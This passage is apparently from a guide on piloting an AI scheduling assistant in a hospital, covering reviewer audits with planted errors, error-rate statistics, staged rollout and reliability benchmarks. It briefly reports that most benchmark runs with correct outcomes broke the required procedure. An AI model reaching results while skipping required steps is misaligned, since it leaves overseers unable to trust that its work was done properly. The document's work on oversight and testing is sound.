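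The hospital should tell staff that it plants errors in some proposals, but not which ones, and should tell them soon after each one whether they caught it. This feedback may itself improve their work. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a language model. For some people the model always argued for the right answer, and for others it always argued for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right model persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and the always-wrong model 21 per cent. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, so people hadn't learned to distrust the always-wrong model.

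Many hospital reviewers are in the second position, because a consultant who accepts a routine rating may never hear what happened to the patient. Planted errors provide some of the missing feedback, and so would a monthly list of past approvals that turned out to be wrong.

IMDA recommends tracking the override rate, the share of the assistant's proposals that reviewers change or reject, and notes that a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. It may also mean that the assistant is rarely wrong. The override rate alone can't separate the two, as these invented results for 400 proposals show:

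| Proposals that are wrong | Errors caught | Correct proposals refused | Override rate | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 0% | 1.2% | 3.2 |
| 10% | 12% | 0% | 1.2% | 35.2 |
| 2% | 44% | 10% | 10.7% | 4.5 |

The first two rows have the same override rate, but more than ten times as many errors get through in the second. Planted errors expose the difference, since the first reviewer catches 60 per cent of them and the second catches 12 per cent. The hospital can also use these catch rates to estimate how many real errors the assistant made. If reviewers found 4.8 real errors a day and catch 60 per cent of planted ones, the assistant probably made about 8. A high override rate isn't reassuring either. The reviewer in the third row refuses 43 proposals a day, 39 of which are correct.

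Response times can also help show whether a reviewer has read the work. Nobody can compare a two-page letter with a summary in four seconds, so a reviewer who approves that fast almost certainly hasn't read both. A long response time shows less, because the reviewer may have been on the phone. Dissanayake and colleagues point out that activity on the screen isn't evidence that someone has examined the work. The log should also record whether the reviewer opened the original document before deciding.

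IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's, but the hospital should not assume that these reviewers are the ones making mistakes. If five clerks approve everything and a sixth refuses 3 per cent, the sixth may be the only one who reads each case before deciding. A supervisor can find out by checking a sample of her refusals against the records.

Reviewing habits change with experience, so one audit at the start isn't enough. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed how people use Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with several hundred sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift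 from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary, which may be a sensible way to supervise a programmer's tool. But experience may not explain the whole difference, because people who stay with a product for hundreds of sessions may have trusted it more from the start.

Watching an assistant and interrupting it works when a person can stop and undo what it does. A binding offer needs approval before it is sent, because the supplier may accept it before a buyer sees it in the log. The approval screen for these four roles therefore shouldn't have an "approve all" button, even for experienced reviewers. The hospital should repeat the planted-error test every few months, and if a reviewer's catch rate falls, it should first check whether she has too many cases.

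## How to test the assistant, widen its role or withdraw it

Planted errors show how many mistakes the reviewers catch, but the hospital also has to learn how many the assistant makes. It can do this in four stages that expose patients to those mistakes gradually.

| Stage | What the hospital does | What this can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Runs the assistant on old requests with known answers | Broken rules, and different answers to the same request | How the assistant copes with this month's patients and diary |
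| Silent trial | Runs it on live requests and hides the output until someone has scored it | The error rate on current work, beside the clerks' own | How staff and patients react to the output |
| A few users, full review | Lets trained clerks use it and check every proposal | Whether clerks catch its errors, and how long that takes | Whether busier or newer clerks would do as well |
| Limited live use | Lets all clerks use it in a few clinics | Effects on patients, complaints and workload | Very rare errors, and problems peculiar to other clinics |

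After the last stage, the hospital decides whether to widen the assistant's role, hold it where it is or withdraw it.

Past cases are often too easy. In the first pilot of Huyut's simulated bank, each case was a single message that stated how many days had passed, and the models handled at least 97 per cent of cases correctly. When Huyut then used calendar dates, a longer manual, combined requests and a follow-up message from the customer, the share fell to between 87 and 92 per cent, depending on the set-up. The hospital should therefore keep its patients' own wording, such as "not next Tuesday or the one after", rather than tidy it into a form.

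Testing should also check how the assistant reached each result. Huyut cites CXBench, a test of regulated customer service, in which about 80 per cent of the runs with the right outcome broke the required procedure. An assistant that never looked up the consultant's time limit could still make a correct booking by luck. IMDA recommends testing the whole workflow for this reason. It also recommends repeating each test with small changes to see whether the result is stable.

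### How much evidence a low error rate needs

If the assistant's true error rate is *p*, the chance that it makes no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, which is the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate after an error-free run. If the true rate were higher than this, the chance of an error-free run would be less than 5 per cent.

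| Clean cases | Error rate they support | Time needed at 400 requests a month |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Below 1% | 3 weeks |
| 3,000 | Below 0.1% | 7½ months |
| 30,000 | Below 0.01% | Over 6 years |
| 300,000 | Below 0.001% | Over 62 years |

If the assistant makes one error in 300 cases, the hospital can conclude only that the error rate is below about 1.6 per cent. It would need about 475 cases with only one error to conclude that the rate is below 1 per cent.

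The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only 60 per cent, 300 apparently clean cases support an error rate below about 1.7 per cent. The cases have to be independent too. Running 30 letters ten times each produces 300 results, but they are weak evidence about any kind of letter that isn't among the 30.

A short pilot therefore can't show that an assistant is free of rare but serious errors. The hospital releases 40 pieces of repaired equipment a month, so three months without an error support only a claim that the error rate is below 2.5 per cent. Supporting a claim of below 0.1 per cent would take more than six years without an error, and the supplier would have replaced the model several times by then.

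### Twenty bookings in a row

At 400 requests a month, the hospital moves about 20 appointments every working day. If each booking has an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of a day with no wrong bookings, the assistant would have to get about 99.7 per cent of bookings right.

*τ-bench* (2024), in which models serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline, introduced a measure of consistency called pass^k. This is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task, averaged across tasks. If it succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is:

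pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. An agent that succeeds in 9 attempts out of 10 has a pass^3 of 84/120, or 70 per cent. Pass@k requires only one success in *k* attempts, so the same agent would have a pass@3 of 100 per cent. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several answers and keep the one that works, but a patient gets only one booking, so it needs to be right.

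Errors tend to cluster in particular tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an earlier result in which GPT-4o succeeded in 61 per cent of single attempts at the shop's tasks, but in all eight attempts at only 25 per cent of the tasks. If every task had carried the same 61 per cent chance, it would have succeeded in all eight attempts at only about 2 per cent of them. The model must have handled some tasks dependably and others hardly ever. Newer agents show the same pattern. On one kind of routing decision in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), 11 of 13 agents got no task right in all three attempts. Asking such an agent again won't help, but the hospital can find the requests it keeps getting wrong and send them to a clerk.

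Scores on the successors to *τ-bench* vary widely. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3 per cent on technical support for phone customers. In Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, the best score at the start of December 2026 was 51.3 per cent, by Qwen3.8 Max. The banking agent has to find the bank's rules in a large collection of documents, much as the hospital's assistant would. Finding them is only part of the difficulty. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), the best models in the banking benchmark's published results solved about 25 per cent of tasks, and only about 40 per cent when the relevant documents were already in their instructions.

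These appear to be ordinary success rates, and pass^k can only be the same or lower. CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard* lists both measures for in-car assistants. GPT-5.2 averaged 68 per cent on single attempts and 53 per cent on three in a row, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 67 and 58 per cent. A buyer who looked only at single attempts would have picked the less consistent model. Claude Opus 4.6 also fell from 80 per cent on basic tasks to 46 per cent on those that required it to resolve an ambiguity, and patients' messages are often ambiguous.

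### Long tasks and dependable ones

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. It uses these times to estimate the length of task that a model completes half the time (its 50 per cent horizon) and four times out of five (its 80 per cent horizon). In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

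The horizons are much shorter at 80 per cent success. Marcus made this point about the Mythos result in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, and argued that a graph requiring only 50 per cent success doesn't address reliability at all. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes the 80 per cent figure as more useful for deciding what to hand over without review. But even 80 per cent success would mean four wrong bookings a day at the hospital. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

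Dependability may still be improving quickly. METR has found very similar trends in the length of task AI can complete at 50 and 80 per cent success, and expects similar trends at higher success rates. But Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that progress on real work has been slower. He says the length of task OpenAI's systems could handle inside the company at 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's chart would suggest.

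*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, matters more to the hospital than either horizon. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes it as showing that models kept improving at coding but remained weaker at tasks that need judgement. Software can check whether an appointment falls within the consultant's limit, but it can't easily check whether a remark about breathlessness matters. A better model may therefore mostly remove errors that the hospital could already catch.

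### A sample pilot for appointment changes

In this plan, the assistant prepares changes to routine follow-ups and a clerk approves each one. All the figures are illustrative.

The hospital first measures the clerks' own error rate. A supervisor checks 600 changes that clerks made unaided and finds 12 wrong, 6 of which reached a patient. Without this baseline, the hospital could not tell whether an assistant with a 2 per cent error rate was better or worse than the clerks. The supervisor counts an error as serious if the booking is for the wrong patient, exceeds the consultant's time limit or overlooks a symptom.

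| Stage | Cases | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | 300 old requests in three wordings each, and 300 messages that mention a symptom | At least 285 requests handled correctly in all three wordings; every symptom passed to a nurse |
| Silent trial | 800 live requests over two months | No serious errors and at most 15 others |
| A few users, full review | Four clerks, 300 requests and 50 planted errors over three months | Clerks catch at least 37 planted errors; no serious error reaches a patient |
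| Limited live use | Two clinics, 1,200 requests over 24 weeks | At most 12 wrong bookings reach patients, none of them serious |

Fifteen errors in 800 cases would support an error rate below 3 per cent, and catching 37 of 50 planted errors would support the claim that clerks catch at least 60 per cent of errors. The earlier cost comparison assumed both figures, so passing both tests would provide evidence for them, though the clerks may be unusually alert with so many planted errors. In the last stage, 12 wrong bookings in 1,200 would match the 1 per cent that reached patients before.

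During the silent trial, the supervisor should score the assistant's proposal and the clerk's booking without knowing which is which. Even if the trial finds no serious errors, the true rate could still be almost 0.4 per cent, or about one and a half serious errors a month, so clerks continue to approve every change.

The hospital should report results by patient group, alongside the bias test on matched letters. If 40 of the 800 patients need an interpreter and the assistant makes no errors with them, its true error rate for that group could still be as high as 7.5 per cent. The hospital can add old requests from such patients until it has enough to judge, and should keep the assistant's role for that group unchanged until then.

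The plan also needs stopping rules:

- The hospital removes the assistant's access the same day if a serious error reaches a patient or the assistant changes a booking without approval.
- It pauses the pilot if four wrong bookings reach patients in one week. At 50 requests a week and the clerks' old rate, chance alone would cause this less than once in 500 weeks.
- It pauses the pilot if the clerks' catch rate falls below 60 per cent.

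The hospital should settle all of these before it sees any results, and give the decision to someone who hasn't promised savings from the assistant. It shouldn't repeat a failed stage without changing anything. An assistant with a 3 per cent error rate has only about a 3 per cent chance of passing the silent trial, but ten attempts would give it more than a one in four chance of passing at least once.

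If the pilot succeeds, the hospital can add clinics, or consider letting the assistant make routine physiotherapy bookings without a clerk's approval. It should make only one of these changes at a time. To judge whether the assistant can safely act alone, the hospital should use the error rate of the unreviewed proposals from the silent trial. Results from the approved bookings would make acting alone look safer than it is, because clerks removed some of the errors.

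### One phased rollout and two reversals

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, followed a similar sequence with AI coding assistants, according to a case study in IMDA's framework. After testing for common failures and attacks, it introduced two assistants in October 2025 for its own employees only. Employees could use the assistants only on lower-risk systems and couldn't connect them to outside tools. Meanwhile, GovTech built central logging and a controlled way to make such connections. In a second phase, which was beginning when IMDA published the case study, GovTech planned to include developers in other agencies and, later, outside contractors.

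GovTech also relaxed some restrictions as it went. It found that constant approval requests were tiring the people who had to answer them, so it let users run some commands freely inside an isolated environment. The case study gives no error rates or thresholds, so it shows how an organisation can stage a rollout but not how safe the result was.

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced the number of calls. The bank's union disputed this, saying calls were rising and managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts, apologised to the staff and admitted that its assessment of the roles had been wrong.

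Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in early 2024 that its assistant was handling two-thirds of customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

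Both companies committed to a smaller role for staff before they knew enough about the work that would remain, though neither reversal shows how often the assistants were wrong. The hospital should keep its clerks' posts until it has tried the assistant in limited live use through a busy winter, because it can withdraw the assistant only while someone can take the work back.

### What should trigger a retest

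A successful pilot applies to the assistant and the conditions that the hospital tested. IMDA advises organisations to define in advance which changes will trigger a review. For appointment changes, the list could be:

| Trigger | Example | Minimum response |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The supplier replaces the model but keeps the product name | Rerun the past cases, then a short silent trial |
| New tool | The assistant can now book hospital transport | Score the new step and test the whole chain |
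| Changed rules | A consultant shortens the follow-up interval from six weeks to four | Update the correct answers and rerun the past cases |
| Unusual demand | A strike triples the number of requests | Limit the assistant to the volume tested and check results daily |
| Worse results | Clerks reject twice as many proposals as last month | Return to full review until someone finds the cause |

IMDA suggests a lighter review for minor changes, such as refining the assistant's instructions. That's sensible for paperwork, but the hospital shouldn't skip the test, because a small change can have a large effect. In the emergency triage tests, one added instruction made a model change its ratings almost four times as often. In Huyut's bank, one model's share of correct cases varied by 11.5 percentage points depending on the software around it. It ranked first of four models when a second copy reviewed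 its actions, and last when it had to search for the bank's policy. The differences in ranking could partly be chance, but rerunning 300 stored requests takes little effort.

The hospital can retest the assistant after a change only if it knows about the change. Its contract should require the supplier to tell it about a new model and to keep the old one available until the hospital has finished testing.

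### Keeping staff able to do the work

IMDA warns that staff may lose basic skills as agents take over their tasks, and may no longer know how to run a critical process by hand when an agent fails. Entry-level work is a particular concern because new staff learn from it. A clerk who has only approved proposed bookings may not know that the heart failure clinic needs a blood test first, so won't notice when the assistant omits it.

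The hospital could send a random 5 per cent of requests, about one a day, to clerks without a proposal from the assistant. This would keep the clerks in practice and give the hospital an up-to-date human error rate to compare with the assistant's. New clerks should handle all their requests without proposals until their error rate matches their colleagues'.

The hospital should also switch the assistant off for a morning every few months, because one request a day doesn't prepare a team for losing it altogether. If the clerks fall badly behind, there are too few of them or they are out of practice, and the hospital should fix this before widening the assistant's role.

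### Fixed exclusions or a review date

The hospital also has to decide whether the steps it has barred the assistant from taking should stay off limits indefinitely. A fixed exclusion is easy to explain and enforce. Staff don't have to argue about it again whenever a supplier releases a new model, and a manager under financial pressure can't treat an upcoming review as permission to start preparing to hand those steps over.

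But a fixed exclusion can outlast the reason for it. The best score on the banking version of *τ-bench* has roughly doubled since the first published results, and the laws on automated decisions are changing. However, leaving the question open means repeated reviews, which take up the time of the same consultants and engineers.

A yearly review is a reasonable compromise, as long as the exclusion continues unless the hospital decides to lift it, even if a review meeting is missed. At each review, the hospital should check whether the reason for the exclusion still holds, which a higher benchmark score rarely shows. For ranking referrals, it could look at the results of a silent trial and at whether consultants now read every letter in time.

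Equipment release is different, because no pilot of a practical length can show that the error rate is low enough. A review would be worthwhile only if the way errors are detected had changed, such as through a new electrical test that independently stops a faulty pump from leaving the workshop. Otherwise, the hospital can renew the exclusion without paying for another trial.
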